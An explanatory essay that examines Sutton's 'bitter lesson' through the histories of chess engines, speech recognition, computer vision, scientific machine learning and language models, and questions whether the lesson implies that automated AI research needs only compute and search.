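# The bitter lesson as an argument that AI progress needs little human insight

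## What does the bitter lesson say, and how is it extended to AI research itself?

The bitter lesson is the claim that, over the history of artificial intelligence (AI), general methods that exploit growing computation have won in the long run over methods that rely on built-in human knowledge. Richard Sutton (2019) made this claim in a short essay, *The Bitter Lesson*. Sutton is a computer scientist at the University of Alberta and one of the founders of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error. Researchers have cited the essay hundreds of times, and some people take it further than he did. They reason that if AI advances by using more computation, then AI progress needs little human insight, and an automated researcher (an AI system that proposes, runs and interprets research with little or no human help) needs only to scale up computation and search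 well. This conclusion could be wrong even if Sutton's historical claim is entirely right.

### Sutton's argument

Sutton starts from the exponentially falling cost of compute, the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI system, which researchers count in floating-point operations (FLOP). The familiar example of this trend is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Sutton argues that most AI researchers have worked as though the compute available to their systems were constant, which leaves them little to improve except the knowledge they put in. But compute grows massively over a period only slightly longer than a typical research project, so adding knowledge can look sensible during one project and still turn out badly over several.

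Two kinds of technique, search and learning, can use the extra compute. Search generates and tests many candidates, such as possible chess moves, while learning adjusts a system's parameters from data or experience. Both are general methods, meaning that they work across many domains and keep improving with more compute. In a September 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Sutton said these methods "have just totally won". He recalled that the field once called them "weak methods" because they used only general principles, and called systems full of human knowledge "strong".

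He condenses the history of chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision into four observations. Researchers have often tried to build knowledge into their agents. Doing so always helps in the short term and satisfies the researcher personally. In the long run the gains level off, and the built-in knowledge even gets in the way of further progress. The breakthrough eventually comes from the opposite approach, which scales computation by search and learning. The lesson is bitter because researchers did not want that approach to win.

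Sutton's argument depends mostly on the claim that methods with built-in human knowledge level off as compute grows. Suppose, for illustration, that the price of compute halves every two years, and that a program full of expert rules plays as well as a plain search program with *k* times its compute. If the expert program gains nothing from faster machines, the plain one catches up after 2 log₂ *k* years, which is under seven years for *k* = 10 and about thirteen for *k* = 100. If the expert program gains just as much from faster machines, *k* stays the same, and the expert program keeps its lead at equal budgets. So cheaper compute alone does not defeat built-in knowledge. Sutton gives three reasons why such knowledge stops a method from scaling well. Human knowledge tends to complicate a method in ways that make it harder to scale, time spent on one approach is taken from the other, and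 researchers become psychologically committed to the approach they have invested in.

Sutton presents these as tendencies. He writes that knowledge and computation tend to conflict in practice but "need not run counter to each other", which leaves room for methods that combine them. Michael Nielsen, a physicist who has written widely on neural networks, points out in his notes on the essay that Sutton's word "ultimately" sets no date. It could mean five years or a hundred, so a researcher planning the next decade cannot tell from it whether to bet on knowledge, compute or a mixture.

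Sutton closes by arguing that researchers should stop looking for simple ways to write down the contents of minds, such as ideas about space, objects, other agents or symmetries, because these reflect an endlessly complex outside world. He says they should build in "only the meta-methods that can find and capture this arbitrary complexity". He wants agents that can discover as people do, and he thinks that building in what people have discovered makes it harder to see how discovery works.

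Taken literally, this would leave almost nothing built in, yet Sutton's own examples keep something. He notes that modern vision networks still use convolution, which applies the same small filter at every position in an image. Convolution is an inductive bias, an assumption built into a learning method that makes it favour some solutions over others. Martin (2025) treats such assumptions as part of the "structure" that researchers impose on models, and his example of structure that held models back is the hand-designed image features of earlier computer vision. Other inductive biases are very useful, including symmetries, which are on Sutton's list of things to leave out. Nielsen quotes the physicist Kyle Cranmer on problems in lattice field theory, a way of calculating particle physics on a grid, that were close to hopeless for ordinary deep learning and became workable once researchers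 enforced the symmetries of the problem. Cranmer thought that learning without that bias seemed to take much more data and compute, perhaps exponentially more.

Sutton restated the lesson in a lecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in May 2026. According to The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026), he repeated that building in knowledge "plateaus and even inhibits further progress", and said he wanted an agent's mind that "contains nothing specific to the world". He spent much of the hour on his own design, OaK (for "options and knowledge"). It depends on reliable continual learning, the ability of a neural network to learn new things without losing old ones. He said researchers have needed this for forty years and "we don't have it yet". He also thinks the core of a generally intelligent agent might fit into about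 five pages of code. Sutton therefore accepts the lesson but thinks the right general method still has to be found.

### Three meanings of "human insight"

People who argue over whether AI needs human insight can mean different things by "insight". One is domain knowledge, which is what people know about a particular task, such as the value of a rook on an open file or the sounds that make up a word. Another is method choice, which means deciding which general method to develop and scale. The third is the choice of problem and of how to measure success. Sutton's essay attacks domain knowledge, and nearly all of his evidence concerns it.

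Sutton says little about how to choose a method beyond naming search and learning, which cover a vast number of possible programs, most of which would do nothing useful with a larger computer. In speech recognition, he writes, hand-built knowledge became a waste of time when massive computation became available "and a means was found to put it to good use". Somebody had to find that means, and Sutton does not discuss how they did it. His reason for expecting domain knowledge to lose its value also does not apply to knowledge of methods, because a good general method is by definition one that gains from more compute.

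Peike Li recalls a similar reply from 2019, in which the computer scientist Shimon Whiteson answered Sutton with a "sweet lesson" that attention (the mechanism by which a language model relates the words of a text to one another), self-play and reinforcement learning itself are all human inventions. Li thinks Sutton and Whiteson describe the same contest at different layers, and that human knowledge "keeps moving upstream" as scaling takes over the layers below. On this view, scaling has already replaced the human design of features but cannot yet replace the human design of architectures. Whether it will is an open question.

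The choice of problem and measure hardly comes up in Sutton's essay because his cases came with both. The rules of chess and Go define a win, and anyone can check a speech recogniser against a transcript. Elsewhere this choice is often the hard part. The management scholar Ethan Mollick had suggested that any organisation able to define quality and supply enough examples might benefit from the lesson. *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* (2025) replies that most organisations find it incredibly hard to state their objectives clearly, if they can do it at all. In *The Second Half* (2025), the AI researcher Shunyu Yao makes a related point about AI research. Now that one recipe for reinforcement learning works across many tasks, he expects attention to move from solving problems to defining them, and evaluation to matter more than training. Sutton's recent work would automate part of this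 job too, since an OaK agent sets its own sub-problems, though it does so in pursuit of a reward.

### From the lesson to automated research

Anna Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, separates two readings of Sutton that circulate among machine-learning researchers. The soft reading is that approaches relying on human knowledge have historically lost to approaches relying on computation, and the hard reading is that scale is all you need. Rogers doubts that many researchers who work seriously on language hold the hard reading, because scaled-up large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots) still get facts wrong and confuse the text they are processing with instructions. Even the soft reading is uncomfortable, because it suggests that researchers have little to contribute intellectually. She notes that some researchers see their remaining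 role as designing the best way to use computation, or as defining problems and evaluating solutions. The soft reading therefore still leaves people to choose the methods, the problems and the measures of success.

The argument that automated researchers need only compute is an attempt to get from something like the soft reading to something like the hard one. Laid out in steps, it runs:

1. In each domain that Sutton examines, search and learning overtook the knowledge that people had built in.
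2. AI research is itself a domain, and researchers' judgement about what to try is its domain knowledge.
3. Computers can run AI experiments and score the results automatically, on a scale that grows with compute.
4. Search and learning will therefore overtake researchers' judgement in AI research too.
5. Automated researchers therefore need only scale and search.

This argument is a reconstruction. The writers who come closest to it defend some of its steps, but most stop before its conclusion. Jeff Clune, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, proposed in 2019 that search should produce learning algorithms themselves. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) gives a reason to think that language models make AI research as a whole searchable. Older automated methods looked for network designs or algorithms within a space that people had defined beforehand, whereas a language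 model can state an idea in ordinary language and test it by running code, so nobody has to list the options first. *SimpleEvol* (2026) explicitly applies the lesson to language-model agents that search for problem-solving heuristics. It argues that elaborate hand-designed search procedures do not reliably help, and that a simpler framework lets improvements in the underlying model show up more directly in the solutions.

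Some researchers defend automatic scoring. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, think AI companies may automate AI research and development before most other work, partly because it is "a primarily digital domain with many clear measures of success". They also list obstacles, including limited compute for experiments and tasks that resist automation. *Barbarians at the Gate* (2025) makes a narrower case for research on the performance of computer systems, where simulators let researchers check proposed solutions quickly before deploying them. Its sequel, *Let the Barbarians In* (2025), still predicts that human researchers will turn to formulating problems and setting strategic direction. The AI company Anthropic has built an automated researcher for alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as their developers intend.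 Anthropic says the system "turns compute into alignment progress" and is meant to take over well-specified problems so that people have time for the vaguer, riskier projects that most need human judgement.

In *Automating AI Research*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by arguing that most AI research never used much human insight, rather than that search will outdo it. People take a system that works, scale up some part of it, see what breaks, engineer a fix and scale again. Paradigm-shifting ideas such as the transformer, the network design behind current language models, arrive only occasionally. Clark thinks AI systems cannot yet invent radical new ideas, but he still considers it a safe bet that fairly uncreative systems could push themselves forward, though more slowly than creative ones would. The weak point in his argument is the inference that insight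 is unimportant because it is rarely needed. A few ideas in a decade could account for a large share of the progress, and counting how researchers spend their days would not reveal this.

Only the historical step of the five is Sutton's. He never treats AI research as another domain like chess. He comes closest when he says that the search should be "by our methods, not by us", but there the methods search for good approximations to the complexity of the world, and "we" build in the methods themselves. A defender of the extended argument could fairly reply that Sutton asks for agents that can discover as people do, and people discovered learning methods, so an agent that fully met his description could presumably discover them too. The extension is therefore a natural one, but the record of chess and speech recognition doesn't support it, because the machine didn't choose the general method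 in any of those cases.

The extension to AI research also adds automatic scoring. In chess, the evaluator, the automatic test that scores candidates in a search, comes with the rules. In AI research, somebody has to choose one, and none of the many clear measures of success is necessarily the right one. A program can easily measure how well a small network predicts text, but a researcher usually wants to know something else, such as whether an idea will still help in a much larger system or on tasks nobody has tested.

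The extended argument also assumes that a lesson from past domains applies to AI research. Danilo Rezende, a researcher at DeepMind whom Nielsen also quotes, suggests that the lesson applies more where domain knowledge is weak or hard to express mathematically. Knowledge of which AI ideas will work is arguably both, which supports the extension. In the 2025 interview, Dwarkesh Patel asked Sutton what would become of the lesson once there were millions of automated researchers, whose numbers grew with compute. Patel suggested, contrary to the extended argument, that so much expert labour might make hand-crafted solutions worthwhile again. Sutton doubted that, since AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, had improved on its predecessor by dropping human knowledge. But he also called the lesson "an empirical observation about a particular period in history" and said that it need not hold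 for the next seventy years.

Even if search and learning do overtake researchers' judgement, an automated researcher might still need more than scale and search. AlphaZero started with only the rules of its games and no human chess knowledge, but it acquired a great deal of chess knowledge through training. An automated researcher might similarly learn its own research taste, the skill of judging which experiments and ideas are worth pursuing before the results are known, and rely on that instead of human taste. The research would then depend on insight as much as before, though less of it would come from people.

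## Did human knowledge lose in chess, Go, speech and vision?

Hand-written knowledge did lose in all four of Sutton's cases, as researchers stopped specifying what matters in a position, a sound or an image and let programs learn it. But the systems that replaced it still depended on other human ideas, such as tree search and the layout of a neural network. In chess, which has the fullest record, hand-written knowledge lasted longer than Sutton's brief account suggests, and programmers are still adding chess-specific parts to the strongest programs.

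### Deep Blue

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Sutton attributes the win to "massive, deep search". The designers' slides for Hot Chips, a conference on processors, describe 30 linked computers, each with 16 chess chips, that together examined about 200 million positions a second.

But no machine can search chess to the end, so a program has to stop somewhere and use an evaluation function to estimate which side is better. According to Nielsen, Deep Blue's evaluation function used roughly 8,000 features of the position, many of them based on experts' analysis of games that its predecessors had lost. He quotes an example from the team's overview paper, by Murray Campbell, Joseph Hoane and Feng-hsiung Hsu. A rook is worth more on a file that no pawn blocks. If the blocking pawn could leave the file by capturing an enemy pawn, Deep Blue gave the rook about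 half the extra value it would get on a clear file. The team considered this feature critical in the second game of the match.

According to slides presented at Hot Chips, Deep Blue's designers aimed to include every evaluation term from chess books, plus terms for every known weakness of computer players, and they ranked chip speed as "secondary" to fitting everything on one chip. In an ordinary program, each extra piece of chess knowledge takes time to calculate and leaves less time for search. Special hardware eased that trade-off, so more compute let Deep Blue use more human knowledge as well as search deeper. Nielsen calls the machine a hybrid, which fits the evidence better than Sutton's "simpler, search-based approach".

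Some researchers complained at the time that brute force was not a general strategy, and they had a point, since Deep Blue's chips could only play chess. They also complained that people don't play chess this way. *The Wrong Classroom* (2019) takes that complaint seriously, arguing that researchers had chosen chess because they believed a machine would have to think somewhat like a person to master it. If the aim was to understand human intelligence, then a win by deep search is little evidence that their ideas were wrong. This defence doesn't apply to speech recognition or computer vision, where people want the transcript or the label for its own sake.

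### From AlphaGo to AlphaZero

Hand-written evaluation never worked well in Go. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, explains that the game is so subtle that nobody found rules of thumb that worked, so programs had to learn from games. DeepMind's AlphaGo learned first from a database of human games and then by playing against itself. In 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned from self-play alone and won all 100 games against the version that had beaten Lee.

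AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess). Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe how it learns. For each position *s*, a neural network outputs **p**, a probability for each move, and *v*, an estimate of the final result. A procedure called Monte Carlo tree search then explores continuations, favouring moves that the network rates highly and that the search has visited little so far. The search produces a better set of move probabilities, **π**. When the game ends, the rules give the true result *z*, which is +1, 0 or −1. Training then adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce

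*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + *c*‖θ‖²

The first term is the error in predicting the result, and the second pulls the network's move choices towards those of the search. The last term keeps the parameters small. A better network makes the search stronger, and the stronger search gives the network better moves to imitate, so the program improves without anyone specifying what each piece is worth.

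AlphaZero therefore did without the evaluation function and the many chess-specific tricks that guided older searches. It still used the rules to generate legal moves, score finished games and encode the board. It also used tree search and a convolutional network, with the same design and almost the same settings for all three games. The only setting that differed was the amount of random noise used to make the program explore, which the team scaled to the typical number of legal moves in each game.

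AlphaZero used computation to acquire the chess knowledge that people had previously written into programs. It used 5,000 TPUs, Google's specialised neural-network chips, to generate self-play games and 64 to train the network. After four hours it was stronger than Stockfish, then the leading conventional chess program. In a 100-game match, the fully trained version won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. It examined only 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million, because it did much more calculation to judge each one.

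Silver and colleagues also gave both programs more time per move and found that AlphaZero's strength grew faster. This is direct but only moderately strong evidence for Sutton's claim that systems full of human knowledge gain less from extra compute. The programs ran on very different hardware, and they differed in both search and evaluation, so the result doesn't show which part of Stockfish limited its improvement.

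Go also provided an early test of whether it is worth building a true and useful fact into a program. Rotating or reflecting a Go board changes nothing under the rules, so every position has eight equivalent forms. AlphaGo Zero trained on all eight. AlphaZero ignored the symmetry, because chess doesn't have it, and still beat a version of AlphaGo Zero by 60 games to 40. The match doesn't show that the symmetry was worthless, since the two programs differed in several other ways and that version of AlphaGo Zero had trained for only three days, far less than the strongest version.

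The convolutional network had its own built-in assumptions. As Silver and colleagues point out, they suit Go because its rules are the same everywhere on the board and depend on neighbouring points. They suit chess less well, because a queen can cross the whole board in one move and a pawn's options depend on its rank. The network worked for chess anyway, but later programmers found that these assumptions had drawbacks.

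### Stockfish and Leela

DeepMind never released AlphaZero, so volunteers built Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on the same design. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, Leela beat Stockfish 53½–46½ in the final of the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC) in May 2019. On its own, that result fits Sutton's essay, published two months earlier, almost perfectly.

But Stockfish won the title back from Leela in July 2020 by the same score, according to the results in Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*. Stockfish still had no neural network, so twenty-three years after Deep Blue, a fast search with a hand-written evaluation could compete with a program that had taught itself.

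A combination of the two approaches finally displaced the hand-written evaluation. In August 2020 Stockfish's developers kept their own search but added a small neural network, called NNUE ("efficiently updatable neural network"), to judge positions. A chess move changes only a few of the network's inputs, so the program stays fast by recalculating only part of it. SamCopeland, in *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement*, put the new version's speed at half that of the old one, but still more than 50 million positions a second.

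The gain was still large. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports two tests, of 60,000 and 40,000 games, in which the network added about 90 Elo points. Chess programmers use Elo to measure playing strength. A player with a lead of *d* Elo points should score 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of the available game points on average, so a 90-point lead corresponds to a score of about 63%.

Stockfish's developers deleted its hand-written evaluation in August 2023. By then it was about 250 Elo weaker than the network, according to the project's documentation, quoted in *SF wiki exploration*. Stockfish still used it for positions that were nearly decided, where its speed mattered more than its accuracy. *Stockfish 2023071120 NNUE for Windows and Linux* (2023) reproduces the developers' explanation that the old evaluation was probably the best of its kind, but took up about a quarter of the code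 and added only about 2 Elo, an advantage that would probably shrink in longer games. This is some of the best evidence for Sutton's claim in any of his four cases, because Stockfish had carried both evaluations for three years, so its developers could measure how much the hand-written one still added, and they expected it to matter less when the program had more time to calculate.

*Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* uses Stockfish to argue nearly the opposite. It points out that Stockfish put a network hundreds of times smaller than Leela's inside a conventional chess search, and claims that the result "crushed Leela overnight". The tournament record is less dramatic. In the first TCEC final after the change, Stockfish beat Leela 54½–45½, only one point better than before, though Leela had presumably improved too. In April 2026, Stockfish won its twelfth TCEC season in a row.

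The small network also depends on a great deal of computation during training. A person can run Stockfish on a phone because other computers have already done that work. Stockfish 18, released in 2026, was trained with a process designed for more than 100 billion positions that Leela had evaluated, and for Stockfish 19 a strong Leela network rescored hundreds of billions of positions. Much of Stockfish's ability to evaluate positions therefore comes from a system that learned by self-play.

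Compute also shapes Stockfish's hand-built search. The developers come up with changes and test them by having versions of the program play each other, often for tens of thousands of games. They use the results to decide which changes to keep.

Stockfish's developers have since reintroduced some chess knowledge. Version 18 gave the network extra inputs that indicate which pieces are under threat. Version 19 added inputs for pairs of pawns and removed some redundant threat inputs. At best, each release gained more than 40 Elo over the previous one, although each also included many other improvements. The programmers chose these inputs, but unlike with Deep Blue's rook rule, training determines how much each one matters.

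Leela Chess Zero's *Transformer Progress* (2024) explains that convolution passes information only between neighbouring squares, so information about a piece in one corner takes at least seven steps to reach the opposite corner. Leela's developers switched to a transformer, in which every square can receive information directly from every other square. They then asked which chess-specific improvements they could make to it.

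Their main idea was that distance on a chessboard depends on how pieces move, so two squares a rook's move apart are close even if they are at opposite ends of the board. They first gave the network an adjustable number for every pair of squares, which made it play as though it were 50% larger. They then added a module called smolgen, which recalculates these numbers for each position. It increased the network's effective size by a further 50% but slowed it by 10%. Their 2024 network needed about 40% less calculation per position than their best convolutional network, and was 270 Elo stronger when each played its first-choice move without searching.

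It is hard to say whether this counts as domain knowledge. The team used their understanding of chess to decide what the network lacked, but they never encoded how a knight moves. They found that most of the trained network's attention heads (the parts that select which squares to draw information from) had learned to match the moves of a particular piece. So the team had mostly built in the ability to learn a chess-like notion of distance. The general change, switching to a transformer, also helped a good deal by itself. Their first transformer, which had no smolgen, already matched the old network with less than half the calculation. *Chessformer* (2026) describes the mature design and reports that Leela used it to finish ahead of fields that included Stockfish in several elite tournaments.

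### Speech and vision

In the 1970s DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, sponsored a speech recognition competition. Many entrants relied on what people knew about words, phonemes (the distinct sounds of a language) and the human vocal tract. Others used hidden Markov models, and Sutton says that these statistical methods won. A hidden Markov model treats speech as the output of a sequence of hidden states, roughly the successive parts of each sound. It has one set of probabilities for moving from state to state and another for the sound that each state produces. A recogniser then looks for the words *W* that make P(*A* | *W*) × P(*W*) as large as possible, where *A* is the recorded audio. The first factor is the probability of that audio if someone says those words, and the second is the probability that someone says them.

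In speech recognition, researchers stopped trying to write rules for recognising each sound. Computers instead estimated the probabilities from recordings and searched through possible word sequences. Many of these systems still divided words into phonemes and used a pronouncing dictionary that people had compiled. The model itself was also a human idea. It makes the simplifying assumption that the next state depends only on the present one, which is false of real speech but makes the calculations manageable. Deep learning later removed more of the hand-built structure, and Sutton sees it as the latest step in the same direction. He gives no error rates, so his account can show which way the field moved but not how much each step contributed.

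Computer vision researchers used to design the features that a program would look for. A well-known example, SIFT (scale-invariant feature transform), picks out distinctive points in an image and summarises the directions in which brightness changes around each one. Convolutional networks learn their features from examples. A reader commenting on the roboticist Rodney Brooks's reply to Sutton said the big lesson of SIFT was that designing features by hand didn't work as well as learning large numbers of them.

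Sutton wrote in 2019 that modern vision networks kept only convolution and certain kinds of invariance. The next year, researchers at Google introduced the vision transformer, which removed most of that too. It cuts an image into small patches and lets each patch use information from all the others, much as Leela later did with the squares of a chessboard. It did somewhat worse than convolutional networks of similar size when trained on about a million images, but better when trained on much larger collections of up to 300 million. The assumption built into convolution thus worked as a substitute for data and became less useful once data were plentiful. This is the pattern Sutton had described for hand-designed features such as SIFT, repeated with a more general assumption.

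*Re-reading The Bitter Lesson* reports a prediction by the vision researcher Vincent Sitzmann that even camera poses, the exact position and orientation from which a picture was taken, will no longer be built into vision systems. This is a bolder prediction than the one about hand-made features, because the knowledge removed would be correct geometry.

### Where the ingenuity went

Brooks's *A Better Lesson* answered Sutton's essay within about a week. Brooks accepts that people no longer put certain knowledge in directly, but he calls it "sleight of hand" to conclude that AI succeeds without people. In his view, their work has moved to designing the network and the training procedure, collecting and labeling enormous datasets, and building special chips to limit power consumption. He wants to count everything a solution requires, including all of this ingenuity.

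Brooks is right that architecture takes human work, as the history of Leela shows. He also thought that making a network learn what convolution provides would raise the cost of training "by many orders of magnitude". The vision transformer did need far more images, perhaps a few hundred times as many as the standard training set. But large companies were willing to train on that many, which Brooks had not expected to be worthwhile.

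He argues that people who label millions of pictures are building in knowledge just as surely as if they had programmed it. That is a fair description of image labelling, and a version of it applies to language models, which learn from text that people wrote. It doesn't apply to AlphaZero, which was given the rules and learned from games it played against itself.

Brooks expected special chips to tie hardware to particular solutions. Deep Blue's chips contained chess knowledge and were useless for anything else, but AlphaZero's worked equally well for chess, shogi and Go. The ingenuity had moved into hardware, as Brooks said, but people could now reuse it. Brooks also argued that Moore's law was slowing. Nielsen agrees that this will gradually weaken the lesson, but he guesses that computation could still become a million times cheaper over the next few decades.

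Whiteson, in his "sweet lesson", accepts that the field throws away nearly all the human ideas it tries, but argues that the roughly 1% that survive are as necessary as the computation. This is hard to establish for any single idea. Convolution looked essential in 2019, but it turned out to be replaceable by attention, another human invention. Still, nobody took the lead in vision by removing the structure and adding compute. Nielsen mentions attempts to recognise images with much more generic networks, which he finds fun but considers something of a stunt because their results are far from the best. So image recognition seems to need some good structure, though not any particular one.

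Nielsen complains that Sutton's "ultimately" has no date, and chess suggests a rough one. Hand-written evaluation remained competitive at the top until 2020, more than two decades after Deep Blue. Nielsen guesses that if someone had tried AlphaZero's approach in 1997, Deep Blue would have beaten it easily, though he admits he has no evidence. A rough calculation supports him. Each of AlphaZero's 5,000 self-play chips could do at most about 92 trillion simple operations a second. If they averaged a tenth of that, the four hours it took to pass Stockfish required about 7 × 10²⁰ operations. The fastest supercomputer of 1997 managed about 10¹² a second, so it would have needed some twenty years. The lesson was therefore almost useless to a chess programmer in 1997, even though it was true. Beating Deep Blue would have taken less training than beating the Stockfish of 2016, but probably still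 more than a laboratory could have done in time.

Nielsen's other objection concerns problems where understanding has contributed more than hardware. His example is integer factorisation, which means finding the prime numbers that multiply together to give a larger number. The obvious method tries every possible divisor up to the square root, which for a 100-digit number means up to 10⁵⁰ divisions. The best general method known for large numbers, the number field sieve, takes roughly

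exp(1.92 (ln *N*)^(1/3) (ln ln *N*)^(2/3))

steps to factor a number *N*, or about 10¹⁶ for the same 100 digits if one ignores smaller factors. Hardware that doubled in speed every two years would need more than two centuries to produce the same gain.

Nielsen thinks it is no answer to say that factorisation isn't AI, because "AI problems" would then mean whichever problems resist human understanding. He seems right to me about that much, since number theory is domain knowledge that people supplied, and its advantage grows as the numbers get larger. Its theorems stay true however much computation is available. Deep Blue's rook rule was only an approximation, so a program that can judge the whole position will sometimes do better without it. As a reader commenting on Brooks's essay said, knowledge should rule out wrong solutions without ruling out right ones. The same reader added that it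 isn't obvious how to do that, and in most of AI people don't have theorems to work with.

The best reply on Sutton's behalf is that the methods that survive are more general than the ones people discard. A rule about rooks helps only in chess, while tree search helps in many games and the transformer works for language, images and chess positions. On this view, Brooks is right that ingenuity moves elsewhere, but each idea there applies more widely, so people need fewer ideas for each new problem. AlphaZero strongly supports this. Silver and colleagues note that earlier chess programs could not be adapted to other problems without significant human effort, whereas AlphaZero played three games with hardly any changes.

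The trend towards generality isn't steady, however. Stockfish's developers deleted thousands of lines of hand-written evaluation and then, a few years later, gave the network special information about threats and pawns. When many people compete on one fixed task, a small specific advantage can be worth having even if it's useless elsewhere or obsolete in a few years. The bitter lesson is therefore more useful for finding methods that will work on the next problem than for winning this year's tournament.

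### Built-in symmetries in science

Scientific machine learning is a harder test of the bitter lesson because the built-in knowledge is often exact. For example, a molecule's energy does not depend on which way the molecule is facing, and researchers can design a network so that its predictions don't either. For outputs that have a direction, they require that *f*(*g x*) = *g f*(*x*), where *g* is a rotation and *f* is the network, so that rotating the input rotates the output in the same way. Unlike a rule of thumb about rooks, these conditions never exclude the correct answer, so Sutton's reasons for expecting the gains from built-in knowledge to level off apply much less obviously.

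Some evidence favours building the symmetry in. Cranmer's lattice calculations needed the symmetries to be workable. In modelling atoms and materials, the talk abstract *Context, Culture, and Craft in Effective AI for Physics* says that networks with built-in rotational symmetry have "transformed how we model atomic systems". The speaker was arguing for such networks, so this shows how some physicists see them rather than how they compare with the alternatives.

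Breso-Pla, Greif and colleagues directly compared two particle physics models. L-GATr has known symmetries built into its architecture, while OmniLearn learns the structure of the data through large-scale pretraining. The two performed about equally well on three difficult tasks, though the data for the final stage of training were too limited to rule out a difference. Physicists can apparently get much the same benefit from either approach, and can choose based on whether they have more theory or more data and compute.

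DeepMind removed a piece of built-in knowledge from its protein structure prediction system, AlphaFold. AlphaFold 2 had a component whose design guaranteed that rotating the whole protein would not affect the prediction. In AlphaFold 3, published in 2024, DeepMind replaced it with a network that predicts atom positions directly and has no such guarantee. AlphaFold 3 covers a wider range of molecules, including DNA and many drugs, and is more accurate on many tasks. This shows that a leading system could manage without the guarantee, but not that the guarantee was a handicap, because DeepMind changed many other things at the same time.

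AlphaFold 3 still relied on human knowledge. Its developers trained it on randomly rotated and shifted copies of each structure, which makes sense only if one already knows that orientation doesn't matter. They had moved a fact about physics from the architecture into the training data, as Brooks would have predicted. This works when rotated copies take almost no computation to make. In lattice field theory, the symmetries are so much larger that a network would have to see an enormous number of transformed copies to learn them, so building them into the architecture still makes sense.

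## Do language models do without human knowledge, and what would that cost?

Language models depend heavily on human knowledge, though nobody writes it into them as rules. They learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of text, nearly all of it written by people. Many people treat the models' success as the best confirmation of the bitter lesson so far, but Sutton isn't sure it is.

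### Sutton's doubts

On the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2025, Patel told Sutton that people use his essay to justify scaling up language models. Sutton agreed that the models are a way of using massive computation, at least "up to the limits of the Internet", but said they are also a way of putting in "lots of human knowledge". He thinks they resemble the losing side in his historical cases. Adding human knowledge makes them better, which feels good, but he expects systems that learn from experience to scale further and overtake them. Language models would then be superseded, as Deep Blue's hand-written evaluation was.

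Sutton also has a more basic objection, about goals. In reinforcement learning, the right action is the one that brings reward, so an agent can test anything people have told it. A model that only predicts text learns what a person would say next, but gets no feedback from the world on whether that is right. He therefore denies that text gives a model any prior knowledge, because prior knowledge is a first guess at the truth and the model has no way to find out what is true. When Patel suggested that predicting the next token is a goal, Sutton replied that it doesn't count because the prediction doesn't change anything in the world.

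This objection is strongest against models that learn from text alone. By 2025 AI companies were also using reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. Sutton conceded in the interview that mathematics is different, because a system can have the goal of finding a proof. In June 2026, according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real*, he described discovery as generating variations, evaluating them and keeping the good ones. He said that ordinary generative AI lacks the evaluation, but he called systems that add it "capable of true creativity and true discovery". One of his examples was Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which runs on a language model, so he apparently accepts that a system can start from human text and still discover things. His remaining argument is a prediction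 about which approach will scale further.

Sutton sees human knowledge in the design of these models as well as in their data. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters to reduce its errors, finds some solution to the training problems. In his view, nothing in it favours a solution that also works on new problems. He said that when a model generalises well, it is because researchers tried different designs until they found one that did. This is difficult to test on language models because, as he pointed out, nobody knows exactly what they were trained on.

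### Free games and expensive text

Rogers thinks the comparison with chess and Go misled people from the start. In *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, she notes that Sutton's essay is about the knowledge of the researchers who build a system, not the knowledge in its training data. A chess program can generate as many games as its computers have time for, choose which positions to study, and trust every result equally. Developers of language models must use the texts that people have already written, and the quality of those texts depends on why people wrote them. A model can produce more text, but Rogers doesn't think this solves the problem, because the model's knowledge came from people.

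Rogers concludes that scaling "exacerbated rather than eliminated our dependence on handcrafted knowledge". Her evidence includes data ablation, in which developers train models on different selections of text and keep those that raise scores on chosen benchmarks. She compares this to the old practice of writing hundreds of language rules by hand, except that developers now supply hundreds of examples of each pattern. She also points out that OpenAI had exclusive access to data from FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, when it reported its results. This is weaker evidence, because access doesn't show that OpenAI trained on the problems, and Rogers mentions reports that Google's Gemini 3 later did better without it.

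Rogers is right about where the knowledge comes from, but how it gets into the model also matters. Part of Sutton's complaint about hand-built knowledge was that it complicates a method and makes it harder to scale. Text avoids this problem because people had already written most of it for other reasons, and the same training procedure works on a thousand books or a million. Language models therefore support Sutton's claim about hand-written rules, but they don't show that a system can do without human data. In this respect they are closer to AlphaGo, which began with human games, than to AlphaZero.

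Rogers also argues that language models will always depend partly on human knowledge, because it is a large part of what they have to model. No physics experiment will reveal what people mean by a word or what they consider polite, and both keep changing. An agent could learn such things by dealing with people instead of reading what they wrote, but Rogers is wary of this too, because if a company let its customer-service chatbot learn on the job, its customers would suffer from the mistakes.

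### Learning from experience

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) proposes an alternative to learning from human data. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Sutton think AI companies have used up, or soon will use up, most of the human data that could still improve a strong system. They also think imitating people limits how capable a system can become. An agent that had learned to reason from people 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical event by spirits, and one from 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People moved beyond each idea by testing it against the world, and Silver and Sutton want agents to do the same.

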